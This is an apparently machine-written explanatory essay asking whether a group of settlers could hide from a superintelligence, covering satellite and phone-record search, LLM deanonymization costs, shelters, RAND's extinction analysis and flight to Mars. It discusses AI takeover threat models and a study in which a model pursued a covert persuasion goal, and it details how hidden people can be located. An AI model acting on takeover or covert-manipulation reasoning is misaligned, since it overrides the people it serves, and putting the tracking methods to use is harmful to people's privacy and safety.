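# Could a group of people escape a superintelligence that watches and models them?

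## What it would mean to escape a superintelligence

A superintelligence is a hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that does nearly all intellectual work far better than any person or human organisation. One strong claim is that nobody could escape such a system. On this view, if a group tried to live apart, the system would find them, predict what they would do and steer their behaviour, and it might even have caused their decision to leave. Whether the claim is true depends a good deal on what "superintelligence" and "escape" mean.

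### Far more intelligent, but not all-knowing

The scientist Michael Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, gives a workable definition of a superintelligence as a system that can rapidly learn to perform far better than an intelligent human being at nearly all intellectual tasks. Nielsen excludes tasks that people already do almost as well as possible, such as noughts and crosses, and puts tasks with no clear standard of "better", such as writing poetry, in a grey zone. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, writing for the website Edge, uses a stricter definition that compares the machine with the best human brains. For questions about escape, the definition should be stricter still and compare the machine with organisations too, because a police force is already much better at finding people than any one officer.

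In the United States, the term now also has a far looser official use. Lauren Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, describes an executive order of September 2026 that required federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The legal definition did not change, and it is broad enough to include a spam filter.

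Even a true superintelligence would be ignorant of a great deal. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) considers what physical law would prevent it from knowing, even with arbitrarily large computing power and memory. The paper starts with the intellect that Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined in 1814, which knows every force and the position of every body, and can therefore see the future as clearly as the past. It responds to Laplace with chaos, in which small uncertainties grow exponentially. Because no measurement is perfect, forecasts of a chaotic system fail after a limited time, which is about ten days for the weather. David Wolpert has derived more abstract limits on what any physical entity can know about the past, present or future, which are described in Scientific American's *Within Any Possible Universe, No Intellect Can Ever Know It All*.

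A superintelligence's limits may be far above the human level, so their existence alone is not much reassurance. Anyone who thinks they have found a hole in its plan has to explain why a much better planner missed it. The more promising holes are those that no amount of thinking would close, such as one left by a measurement that nobody can make.

### Where AI stands in December 2026

No existing system meets the definition, though the best ones are closer to it than most people expected a few years ago. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and called it "almost" an artificial general intelligence, by which he means an AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual work done on a computer. When told to launch a business, the model screened 22 ideas, read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments and produced a plausible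 plan, which it gave a 20 to 40 per cent chance of success. It also rebuilt a famously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the model did not notice that it was joyless until Mollick pointed it out. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that the same model has solved two open problems in theoretical physics.

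Ordinary office work is still harder for AI models than that might suggest. The research group Epoch AI gave models tasks from its own working week and graded them as it would grade its staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leaders in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 per cent. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including the two newest, met the standard for an employee.

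A superintelligence could presumably predict or influence people in any way that a present AI model can, and it might also succeed where present models fail. If a model cannot forecast what somebody will do next month, that is evidence against a superintelligence doing so only if more intelligence could not remove the obstacle. Showing that it could not requires an argument from physics, limits on resources or logic, rather than from test scores.

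### Four senses of escape

Suppose 150 people give up all their networked devices, buy land in a mountain valley two days' walk from the nearest road, and move there to farm. They leave behind relatives, medical records and many years of messages. They might hope that the superintelligence does not know where they are, that it cannot predict them, that it does not steer them, or that they are not in its power. Any one of these can be true even if the other three are false.

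A superintelligence that has lost track of the settlers could still steer or kill them. Suppose it has used the records they left to build a target model, which it uses to forecast what the group will do. It predicts that they will run out of antibiotics in their second winter and send somebody to one of a dozen towns for more. It can put the same leaflet in the pharmacy of every one of those towns, and so steer the visitor without finding the group. If it wanted the settlers dead, it could burn the whole mountain range without knowing which valley they lived in.

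Now suppose a satellite watches the valley and the settlers decide every important question by throwing dice. The superintelligence cannot use its target model to predict what they will do next year. It can still steer them by waiting for each throw and then changing what they encounter next, perhaps by sending a trader with cheap seed or blocking a path. A sheepdog similarly herds sheep without knowing which way each one will bolt. Closed-loop steering like this keeps observing the target and correcting course, so it can work with very short forecasts.

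A superintelligence that only watched the settlers would not steer them. It might foresee every quarrel over the harvest and never send a trader or a leaflet to influence them. The settlers would run their own affairs, but only for as long as it let them. They would therefore be dominated, which means being subject to another's power to interfere at will, even if that power is never used. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) offers a fitting comparison with gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves. This is true even when no human goes near them.

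The last combination is the hardest to picture, since something would have to locate, predict and steer the settlers yet lack the power to interfere with them at will. This could happen if the superintelligence could act only by sending written advice, several governments could switch it off, and the settlers could refuse its letters. If they still read the advice every spring and planted what it wanted, it would steer them as a trusted lawyer steers a client, who remains free to find another lawyer. The arrangement looks fragile, because an adviser that good might persuade the settlers never to refuse its letters and the governments never to switch it off. Of the four senses, this is also the one the settlers can do least about from inside their valley, because it depends on what the superintelligence can do and who else can stop it.

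### Steering, guidance and manipulation

Steering means choosing what people encounter so that they do what the chooser wants. Guidance is broader and includes any influence whose effects on a person the influencer foresaw, whether or not it intended them. If the superintelligence publishes an almanac for farmers everywhere, knowing that the settlers will sow a week earlier because of it, it has guided them, even if it does not care when they sow. Manipulation is a narrower kind of steering that bypasses or corrupts a person's own judgment. Suppose the superintelligence wants the settlers to move away from a contaminated well. A true and complete laboratory report would, on most accounts, steer them without manipulating them, but a false rumour of plague would be manipulation.

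The boundary between those two examples is disputed. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) distinguish a manipulator, who deliberately bypasses or degrades the target's reasoning, from a rational persuader, who offers facts and arguments that must withstand it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes manipulation as influence without the person's full awareness or understanding. Both definitions face difficult cases, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) collects. Nagging and guilt trips are done openly, yet most people call them manipulative. A definition limited to influence that bypasses deliberation altogether would exclude nearly all everyday manipulation. Philosophers also disagree about whether a surgeon manipulates patients by truthfully giving a 90 per cent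 survival rate instead of a 10 per cent death rate, knowing that patients agree to surgery more readily when they hear the first figure.

Manipulation is also hard to measure. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants discussed a question of public policy, finance or health with the model Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal; others read information cards that leaned the same way. The model was able to change both beliefs and behaviour. But the researchers measured success only by whether people changed, which did not separate manipulation from ordinary persuasion, and the model's use of manipulative tactics did not consistently predict its success. The studies also tested short conversations between a chatbot and paid strangers, which are very different from steering a community for years.

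### The claim as a chain

The full claim that nobody could escape requires four conditions to hold. The superintelligence must find the settlers, or at least reach them, as it does with the leaflet. It must also predict them, be able to steer them, and have some reason to make the effort.

The list separates prediction from steering because neither guarantees the other. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, treats them as the two kinds of work that any intelligence does. In Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a critic of the book replies that a weather model able to run its own experiments would forecast better but still have no control over the weather. The settlers with their dice are an example of the converse, control with very little forecasting.

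To break one link is to defeat only those versions of the claim that depend on it.

| Version of the claim | Find or reach | Predict | Steer | Reason to bother with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It could interfere with the settlers whenever it chose | Reach | No | No | No |
| They would die as a side effect of its projects | Reach | No | No | No |
| It would destroy them on purpose | Reach | Hardly | No | Yes |
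| It would bring them to a chosen decision with one push | Reach | Yes, far ahead | Yes | Yes |
| It would keep them on a chosen course for years | Find, and stay in contact | A little ahead | Yes | Yes |

Dice would protect the settlers quite well against the single push. They would do nothing against a fire.

The four conditions are not independent, so multiplying their probabilities would be misleading. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each has an 80 per cent chance of holding. The chance that all four hold would be about 41 per cent if they were independent, 80 per cent if they always held or failed together, and 20 per cent if they conflicted as much as possible. There are good reasons to expect them to support one another. A superintelligence with a strong motive will search harder. Once it has found the settlers it can watch them, which improves its model of them, and it can keep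 correcting, which makes long forecasts less necessary. The dependence can also help the settlers. A participant in the forum thread *superintelligence is not omniscience* observes that a chaotic system stops behaving as you directed once you lose your connection with it, so a group that really did break contact would weaken both prediction and steering.

### Hostile, indifferent or benevolent

We can't infer much about what a superintelligence wants from how capable it is. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that two minds with the same information will converge on the same predictions as they improve, because there is only one reality to check them against, but that nothing comparable makes their goals converge. A superintelligence might also pursue someone else's goals. Nielsen thinks the power such a system confers matters more than whether it has an operator. Even a perfectly obedient machine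 would in effect be hostile to the people in the valley if it served a vindictive government.

To escape a hostile superintelligence, the settlers would have to survive it, which matters more than avoiding its subtle influence. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky uses "defeat" to mean that AI systems kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone, and he argues that they could do this without being superintelligent. He estimates that the computing power used to train the first human-level system could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each. That many copies could search many of the places where the settlers might hide.

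An indifferent superintelligence would not look for the settlers, but it might still kill them. In an interview on the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares describes people dying as a side effect when AIs that do not care about them use the world's resources for their own ends. Hiding would not protect the settlers from that. They would be safer living on land that nobody has a use for and depending on nothing that the machines are likely to consume.

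A benevolent superintelligence would not threaten the settlers' survival, but it would be harder to escape in one respect, because its concern for them would give it a lasting reason to pay attention to them. If a child in the valley had appendicitis, it would want to know. It might respect the settlers' wish to be left alone, or it might arrange for a doctor to get lost and turn up at their door. The settlers would be trying to escape help that they did not ask for and might never recognise as help.

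Two opposing arguments apply to all three cases. The first is that if a superintelligence can foresee how the settlers will respond to anything it does, including doing nothing, it guides them whatever it chooses. On this view, it would still guide them after they moved to the valley, though by different means.

According to the second, 150 farmers would escape because they own nothing that a superintelligence needs and cannot threaten it, so it would have no reason to spend even a little effort on them.

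## Finding people who hide

A search for the 150 settlers would probably start a long way from their valley, with the records they made before they left.

### Records from before the move

Mobile phone records are among the most useful because they log places. In 2013 Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues found that four points, each a rough place and an hour, were enough to single out 95 per cent of the people in a dataset of 1.5 million. Critics replied that the method would fail on a whole country, where many more people share any given route. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye tested that objection in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* (2021), using three months of phone records from a million people. Their model estimates that four points would single out 93 per cent of 60 million people. Their mathematical lower bound is 22 per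 cent with four points and 87 per cent with five.

Anyone who already knows a few places a person visited can match an anonymous trace to that person and see where else they went. Suppose the settlers' phones last connected in the town at the end of the road, and the valley is two days' walk away, perhaps 50 km. A circle of that radius covers about 7,900 square km. The Earth has about 149 million square km of land, so this one clue makes the search area nearly 19,000 times smaller.

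Written records don't include coordinates, and until recently a person had to read them to learn anything from them. Robin Staab and colleagues showed in *Beyond Memorization* (2023) that language models could infer where people live, what they do and roughly what they earn from their comments on the forum Reddit. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) went further and identified the people behind accounts. They tested 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had publicly linked their accounts to their professional profiles. A model summarised each user's posts and removed names and links, then an AI agent searched the web for the person. The agent named 226 users correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for nearly all the rest. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars, so trying all 150 settlers would cost at most $600.

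The success rate would be lower for people who try harder to hide than those who link their accounts to their real names. In a second experiment, closer to the settlers' situation, Lermen and colleagues split the histories of 5,000 Reddit users into two parts a year apart and tried to match the parts among 10,000 candidates. When they set the system so that 99 per cent of its matches were correct, it still matched about a third of the users. A settler who opened a new account in a town library a year after leaving would run a similar risk. A settler who never wrote anything again would avoid that risk, although old posts that mention a favourite mountain range might still suggest where to look.

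### What a settlement gives off

Farming is hard to hide. *Are Isolated Indigenous Populations Headed toward Extinction?* uses a rough figure of nine people per hectare of cleared land. At that density, the settlers' houses and gardens would cover about 17 hectares, or some 680,000 pixels in a satellite image with half-metre pixels. A single new roof is much easier to miss. *A machine learning and remote sensing approach* compared an algorithm for detecting changes in forest with ground surveys. The algorithm found 734 of 926 changes, and 130 of the 192 it missed were smaller than 100 square metres.

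*GlobalBuildingAtlas* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) maps 2.75 billion buildings, most of the world's total, by combining existing maps with a new analysis of about 800,000 satellite images. The new analysis would probably have missed the valley, however clearly its houses showed. The team downloaded images only for areas where an older map already had built-up land, then deleted any detection well outside known settlements because cloud, snow and forest can cause false detections. A map of nearly all buildings can therefore be a poor tool for finding the few in unexpected places.

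Satellites can detect fires by their heat. The satellite sensor MODIS records heat in squares about a kilometre wide, but *Can Fires, Night Lights, and Mobile Phones reveal behavioral fingerprints* (2015) reports that in good conditions it can detect a fire of about 1,000 square metres. The German company OroraTech has newer satellites that record heat in squares 200 metres wide. In *On-Orbit Real-Time Wildfire Detection Under On-Board Constraints* (2026), its engineers describe a system designed to send an alert within ten minutes of a satellite's pass, but they say small, early fires are hard to detect reliably.

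A rough calculation shows why a cooking fire is hard to detect. At a wavelength of 4 micrometres, in the mid-infrared, one square metre of embers at 730°C gives off about 4,500 times as much radiation as the same area of ground at 27°C. But a 200-metre pixel covers 40,000 square metres, so the fire brightens it by only about 11 per cent. Warming the whole pixel by 3 degrees would have the same effect, and a sunny slope can easily be 3 degrees warmer than a shaded one.

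The settlers also have to go to town sometimes, where their walk could give them away. Devices on a Wi-Fi network regularly send the router unencrypted reports about how its signal reached them, and a person walking past changes that signal. In *BFId*, Todt, Morsbach and Strufe (2025) recorded 197 people walking through a room at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and got usable reports for 161 of them. After training on most of the walks, their system identified the walker in the remaining ones with 99.5 per cent accuracy, and the walkers did not need to carry a phone.

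This would work on a settler only if the system had earlier recordings of that person, labelled with their identity. It might therefore recognise somebody who used to shop in that town, but not a newcomer. When Todt and colleagues trained the system with an antenna in one position and tested it with an antenna in another, accuracy often fell below 5 per cent. The system also had to choose among people it had already seen, so the experiment did not measure how often it would mistake a stranger for a settler.

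Other people may be the settlers' biggest problem, because somebody sold them the land, somebody buys their surplus, and they all have relatives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 300 outsiders know roughly where the valley is, and that each has an independent 1 per cent chance per year of mentioning it somewhere a machine can read. The chance that all of them keep quiet for a year is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 per cent. They could also give the place away without naming it. Lermen and colleagues also tested their agent on interviews in which scientists had told an AI about their work. Anthropic had partly removed identifying details before publishing the transcripts, but the agent still appears to have identified nine of 33 scientists.

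### Photographing all the land

If none of these leads worked, a superintelligence could search images of all the land on Earth. With pixels half a metre wide, each square kilometre takes four million pixels, so the 149 million square kilometres of land take about 600 trillion. At one byte per pixel, one full set of images would take up about 600 terabytes, which would fit on 20 hard drives of 30 terabytes each. Zhu and colleagues, a university group, have already processed about 26 trillion pixels, roughly one twenty-third as many.

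Looking through the pictures would not be a serious obstacle either. A person spending ten seconds on each square kilometre would need about 200 working years. But if there were several hundred million copies of the first human-level system, as Holden Karnofsky estimates, each would have less than one square kilometre to examine.

Taking the pictures is harder. A satellite in low orbit moves over the ground at about 7 km per second, so if it photographs a strip 10 km wide, it covers 70 square km per second. At that rate it would cover an area equal to all the Earth's land in 25 days, but because it spends most of its time over sea or in darkness, photographing the land would take about 170 days. Photographing all the land every day would therefore take about 170 such satellites, even if they could photograph continuously and the sky were always clear.

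Existing satellites come closest to this at lower resolution. The company Planet photographs many places up to once a day with pixels about 3 metres wide. The settlers' 17 hectares would fill nearly 19,000 of these pixels. Cloud spoils many of the pictures. Zhu and colleagues looked for images from 2019 with less than 10 per cent cloud, and for some areas they found none from the entire year. Radar satellites work through cloud and at night, but those that provide free global images show much less detail.

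### The false-alarm problem

If the land were divided into 149 million cells of one square kilometre and the software wrongly flagged one cell in every million, each pass would produce about 149 false alarms. If the settlers occupied one cell and the software had a 90 per cent chance of flagging it, each alarm would have about a 0.6 per cent chance of being them. Each alarm would need a second look, perhaps from a drone. Checking 149 alarms would be manageable, but an error rate of one in a thousand would produce 149,000.

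Today's building maps do not suggest that one in a million is close. *A Comparative Assessment of Global Building and Settlement Datasets* (Balogun, Gevaert and colleagues, 2026) checked seven of them against reference maps of 135 cities and communities. In the typical place, 28 per cent of the buildings in the most accurate map, Overture Maps, did not match a real building closely enough to count as correct. Some of these were real buildings with badly drawn outlines, so 28 per cent is not the rate of false villages. But the false detections tended to be small, and the maps that record built-up land on a grid generally did worst where there were fewer than 20 buildings per square kilometre. A hidden village is likely to be small and sparse, so it is the kind of place where the maps are least reliable. *Global Building Area Estimation Products* (Lahrichi, Allabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested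 four products and found that all of them were significantly less accurate in Africa and Asia.

Better software would reduce these errors, but many alarms would still be correct detections of people the searcher isn't looking for. Over five months in 2011 and 2012, MODIS recorded 59,469 fires in a rectangle around Côte d'Ivoire, or about 400 a day. The data do not distinguish a burning field from a gas flare. Even a perfect fire detector would report all 400, and the searcher would have to work out who lit them.

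Online searches have the same problem, because most accounts do not belong to the people being sought. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for it. Let π be the share of searches in which the person really is among the candidates. Let R be the share of those people whom the system identifies correctly, W the share whom it matches to the wrong candidate, and F the share of absent people whom it matches to somebody anyway. The share of its answers that are right, which they call precision, is then

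precision = πR / (πR + πW + (1 − π)F).

When π is small, the reliability of a reported match depends almost entirely on F. The researchers report that even if only one person in 10,000 has a match, their system can find 9 per cent of those matches, with 90 per cent of its answers correct. In a million searches, that is nine correct answers and at most one wrong one, which requires an F of about one in a million or less. But their test included only 5,000 people without a match, too few to distinguish an error rate of one in a million from one in 10,000. At one in 10,000, more than nine answers in ten would be wrong. The result for very rare matches is therefore much less certain than the result for common ones.

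### Joining the clues

Weak clues become much stronger in combination. Picking one cell out of 149 million takes about 27 yes-or-no answers, if each answer halves the remaining area. Knowing that a phone last connected in the town at the end of the road is worth about 14 of those answers. It also makes false alarms rare, because the search can be limited to the 7,900 square km around the town. At one error per million cells, searching that area produces an average of one false alarm in every 126 passes.

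Other clues can finish narrowing the search. Farmers need water and fairly level ground, which rules out much of a mountain range. Comparing this year's images with last year's rules out every village that was already there. Many phones go silent in any month because their owners die or change numbers, but very few groups of 150 people go silent together after visiting the same small town. All this requires little more data than exists now, but somebody has to notice that the land sale, the silent phones and the new field are connected. A superintelligence would have its largest advantage over a police force in this kind of work.

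A false clue can hurt a search as much as a good one helps it. If the settlers' phones last connected in that town because the settlers changed trains there, the search area is wrong, and searching it again won't find them. A careful searcher would consider several explanations and divide its effort among them. That takes more searching, but far less than treating all 149 million cells alike.

Once the superintelligence found the settlers, it could keep track of them fairly easily. If they abandoned the valley and walked 30 km in a day, the next day's search would have to cover about 2,800 square km. They would also lose their fields. A few people who moved constantly through forest would be much harder to follow than a farming village, but they would need another source of food.

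### Which obstacles would last

The best objection to all this is that intelligence does not add sensors. A sensor needs hardware, power and a way to send back its signal, and a superintelligence that could only think would have to work with the sensors other people had installed. Those sensors leave real gaps. Zhu and colleagues, for example, could get no laser measurements of building heights in Africa because such surveys cost too much. If nobody had photographed a hut, the superintelligence could not find it by analysing images.

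Most of those gaps would close if the superintelligence could build things. One ground sensor for every square kilometre of land would take 149 million devices, and manufacturers already make more than a billion smartphones a year. Present industry could also easily build the fleet of 170 imaging satellites. A small solar panel can power a ground camera that takes a few pictures a day.

Physics limits how much detail a satellite can record, because light spreads out as it passes through an opening. The smallest detail that a telescope can separate is about 1.22 × wavelength × distance ÷ mirror width. For visible light from 500 km up, a one-metre mirror gives about 30 cm, and details of one centimetre would need a mirror 30 metres wide. This limit would prevent a satellite from recording readable newspaper print, but not from finding a village. For the mid-infrared radiation from a cooking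 fire, the same one-metre mirror gives about 2.4 metres, compared with OroraTech's 200 metres. The square metre of embers would then make its pixel several hundred times brighter than the ground around it. The present difficulty of detecting small fires is therefore an engineering problem, which a superintelligence could probably solve.

Forest canopy hides a lot from ordinary cameras, but some laser pulses can pass through its gaps. If one pulse in 50 reaches the ground, an aircraft that fires 100 pulses at each square metre still measures about two points on the ground in that square metre. Canopy makes a search slower and more expensive, and it would offer the least protection against sensors on the forest floor.

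Rock and water are more serious obstacles. A few metres of rock block light, heat radiation and ordinary radar, and greater intelligence wouldn't change that. Sunlight barely reaches below 200 metres in the sea, and seawater stops most radio waves much sooner, although sound travels long distances through it. A superintelligence could design better microphones and put them in the water, or put seismometers on the rock, but it would need a great many of them, placed close to whatever it wanted to detect.

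New sensors cannot observe past events, so if nothing recorded the settlers walking into the valley, a satellite launched a year later cannot photograph their arrival, and any tracks they left will have faded. This could protect someone who passed through once and moved on. But the settlers stay and plant the same fields every spring, so a searcher who missed their arrival can look for them again the following year.

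## Bunkers, islands, Mars and interstellar flight

A group that cannot stay hidden could still try to stay out of reach by digging a shelter, sailing to a remote island or leaving the Earth. Its members would be trying to escape in the fourth sense, by not being in the superintelligence's power. Walls or distance would have to protect them even though the superintelligence knew where they were.

### Shelters

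Some people are already building shelters because of AI. *他们不交社保了，还准备把储蓄都花光* (不懂经, 2026), a Chinese reprint of a Business Insider article by Rob Price, describes people in Silicon Valley who are preparing for very powerful AI. One is a safety researcher who asked to be called Henry. His shelter is a tent made for growing plants indoors, with several HEPA filters over the air intake. The pressure inside is slightly higher than outside, so air leaks out through any gap rather than in. Henry expected to pay less than $10,000, including three years' food. Ulrik Horn, an entrepreneur in Stockholm, sells a ready-made version for $39,000.

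The design makes sense against a pandemic, which is the threat Henry has in mind. A HEPA filter should stop at least 99.97 per cent of particles 0.3 micrometres across, so two in a row would let through about one in 11 million, provided neither leaked. The design is weaker against an enemy outside, because the filters don't catch gases, the fan needs electricity, and anybody outside can block the intake. The 150 settlers would also have to come out when their food ran out. At 600 grams of dry food a day each, they would need about 100 tonnes for three years.

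More expensive shelters have much the same weaknesses. *Numerous Billionaires Preparing for End of Society* (Dupré, 2025) describes the underground space of about 5,000 square feet that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has been building in Hawaii. Zuckerberg calls it a "little shelter" and denies that it is a doomsday bunker. Newspapers have reported which island it is on. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, reportedly told colleagues, "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI." The Korea Daily's *AI developers resigning* (September 2026) linked tech workers' purchases of bunkers to warnings from developers who had left Anthropic and Google.

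Most of the preparation that journalists reported in November 2026 was for threats other than a superintelligence. *Doomsday prepping goes mainstream* (Lotz, 2026) reports that, after a run of technology failures, sales at one survival retailer between 27 October and 16 November were up 450 per cent on the weeks before. Customers mainly wanted food, followed by radios, solar generators, battery packs and water filters. *The Public Is Prepping for Disaster* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that generators were selling out on Costco's website, and *Being a prepper once came with a stigma* (Diaz, 2026) also links the new interest to the outages. *The internet's latest obsession* (Walker, 2026) does list an AI takeover among the fears, beside nuclear war and financial collapse, and some of the buyers in Lotz's article worried about cyberattacks led by AI.

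Household emergency supplies suit a failure that somebody will repair. Britain and the European Union have urged households to keep enough for three days. Madhavapeddy (2026), in *AI 'prepping' for the medium term*, points to British advice to open a second bank account in case a cyberattack shuts down the first. Both precautions are sensible for a week without electricity or card payments, but a hostile superintelligence would still be a threat after the supplies ran out.

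### Why some people might survive anywhere

A more general argument for hope is that people live in so many places that killing all of them would be very difficult. The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, examined this argument in a 2025 report on the risk of extinction from AI. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, the report's lead author, Michael Vermeer, explains that the team tried to disprove its hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. The three researchers asked only whether an AI could kill everyone with nuclear weapons, disease or changes to the climate, not whether it would want to.

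They concluded that nuclear weapons would probably leave survivors even if an AI fired all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads. There are too few to hit everyone or contaminate all the farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs. They considered disease more dangerous. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, but they thought a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached. Communities that had shut themselves off would be hard to infect.

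The third method, heating the planet with industrial gases, would not require reaching anybody. Some of these gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer estimates that a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the mass of plastic made each year, could leave no habitable place on Earth. A valley or an island would not protect the settlers from the heat, but a sealed shelter with its own cooling and food might, for as long as the machinery worked.

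RAND's team thought an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the aim of doing so, control of the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people while it prepared, and the ability to keep going without human maintenance. The last is a serious obstacle for present AI. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), RAND's team expected that a sufficiently deadly pandemic would also shut down the infrastructure the AI ran on. A superintelligence with its own robots, mines and power stations would not have that problem, and one without them could wait to attack until it had them.

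Forecasters had made a similar argument in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to debate and estimate the chances of various catastrophes. According to one summary of the discussion, quoted in *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, perhaps the most common argument against extinction by AI was that killing nearly all humans would be difficult. One team noted that about two million people live in the Sahara and that about 10,000 people belong to uncontacted tribes. Another doubted that even an AI obsessed with making paperclips would search every small island and jungle village.

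The tournament's forecasts are weaker evidence about surviving a superintelligence than they seem. The median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record in earlier forecasting contests) gave AI a 0.38 per cent chance of causing extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave it 3 per cent. The superforecasters' figure was low largely because they doubted that AI would become so capable. In a later survey, superforecasters were told to assume that by 2070 cheap AI could do all human work or had transformed the world as thoroughly. Under that assumption, which still falls short of superintelligence, they more than quadrupled their estimate, to 1 per cent.

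The forecasts also depend on the definition of extinction. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that the forecasters counted humanity as extinct if the world population fell below 5,000. Humanity would therefore count as extinct if the 150 settlers were the last people alive, and as surviving if 5,000 people lived somewhere else, even if the settlers died.

### A hazard that looks for survivors

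Dispersal works extremely well against a disaster that strikes once and does not pursue survivors. Suppose, for illustration, that a disaster has an independent 99 per cent chance of killing each of 1,000 isolated groups. The chance that it kills them all is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about one in 23,000, though any particular group still has only a 1 per cent chance of surviving.

If a searcher found and killed a tenth of the remaining groups every year, about five of the 1,000 would be left on average after 50 years. After 100 years, the chance that any were left would be less than 3 per cent. No plague or volcano has behaved like that, so humanity's long record of surviving disasters is weak evidence about a hazard that does. Practical Ethics' *The goodness of being multi-planetary* also distinguishes natural risks, which nobody designed to do the most damage or defeat precautions,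 from deliberate ones. Astral Codex Ten suggests this difference may be why the tournament's participants rated AI as the most likely cause of literal extinction.

RAND's report says that after a pandemic an AI would have to take further action to reach isolated groups, and it treats this as a major constraint. How major depends on how hard it is to find a village, and a superintelligence that could build its own sensors could probably make that much easier. The search could also slow down long before it reached the last group. If the remaining people lived deep underground or kept moving, the share of surviving groups found each year might fall from a tenth to a hundredth, and after a century about 366 of the 1,000 groups would still be there.

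The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns about such risks, has a different objection. *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* argues that conquerors seldom need to kill everybody. In 1940 German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, and the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered. An AI that gained control by forcing a surrender could later kill the survivors by any method, or leave them alive. The comparison is imperfect for the settlers, who might not hear about a surrender and have no government to order one. But the government of the country they live in could surrender, and its police know the mountain paths. The RAND study counts only deaths, so it would not count the settlers' loss of freedom.

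Distance on the Earth's surface adds very little protection. No two places are more than about 20,000 km apart, which an aircraft flying at 900 km per hour covers in 22 hours. Tristan da Cunha in the South Atlantic, often called the most remote inhabited island, lies about 2,400 km from the next inhabited one. That distance can keep out an infection carried by people, since the islanders could turn ships away. But the aircraft would cover it in under three hours, and a searcher could use a map to list the islands to check.

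### Mars

*Ego, fear and money*, a New York Times article (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), describes a 2012 conversation between Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, at Musk's rocket company SpaceX. Musk said he wanted to settle Mars so that people could escape overpopulation and other dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that the plan would work as long as superintelligent machines did not follow them and destroy humanity on Mars too. Musk had not thought of that and was speechless. He soon invested in DeepMind.

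*The control key* (2023), published in Time magazine, gives a milder version of the exchange, in which Musk lists world war, an asteroid strike and the collapse of civilisation, and Hassabis tells him to add AI. That remark alone would make AI another reason to go to Mars, whereas in the version that Metz and colleagues give, AI is a reason to doubt that going would help.

Practical Ethics defends Mars as a refuge from single-planet disasters because the journey acts as a quarantine, weapons would have to cross interplanetary space, and communication delays limit the spread of dangerous information. But it accepts that a malevolent AI would be unlikely to spare either planet, and it expects dispersal only to give people more time to respond, not to keep them safe.

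A superintelligence on Earth might reach a Mars colony quickly. Mars is sometimes about 300 million km away, and a craft moving at 1 per cent of the speed of light would cover that in 28 hours. The superintelligence might not need a craft, because it could send a program by radio. A signal takes about 17 minutes to travel 300 million km, and at 100 megabits per second, a program of 10 terabytes would arrive in a little over nine days. The program would need suitable computers at the other end and a person or machine to run it. A colony that refused all data from Earth would therefore be safer, but it would have to manage without Earth's software updates and medical advice.

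Colonists would be easier to kill than farmers in one respect, because they would depend on pressurised buildings and could not survive outside if one broke. They would probably also depend on supplies from Earth. A commenter on the Practical Ethics post points out that no settlement in Antarctica supports itself, even though Antarctica has air. The best argument for trying anyway, made in a reply beneath the post, is that the sealed, self-sufficient habitats Mars requires would make good refuges on Earth. They would protect people from the gases that worried RAND, but not from an attacker that broke the seals.

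### A race to the stars

A ship with a head start could go further. Suppose the settlers leave at half the speed of light (0.5*c*), and the superintelligence sends a pursuer at 0.99*c* ten years later. After *t* years the ship is 0.5*t* light years away and the pursuer is 0.99(*t* − 10) light years away. The pursuer catches the ship when these distances are equal, about 20.2 years after the ship's departure and 10.1 light years from home. Because moving clocks run slow, only 17.5 years would have passed on board.

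A faster ship would gain a surprising amount of time. These figures assume the same ten-year start and the same pursuer:

| Ship's speed | Caught after, by Earth's clocks | Time on board | Distance from Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1*c* | 11.1 years | 11.1 years | 1.1 light years |
| 0.5*c* | 20.2 years | 17.5 years | 10.1 light years |
| 0.8*c* | 52 years | 31 years | 42 light years |
| 0.9*c* | 110 years | 48 years | 99 light years |
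| 0.98*c* | 990 years | 197 years | 970 light years |

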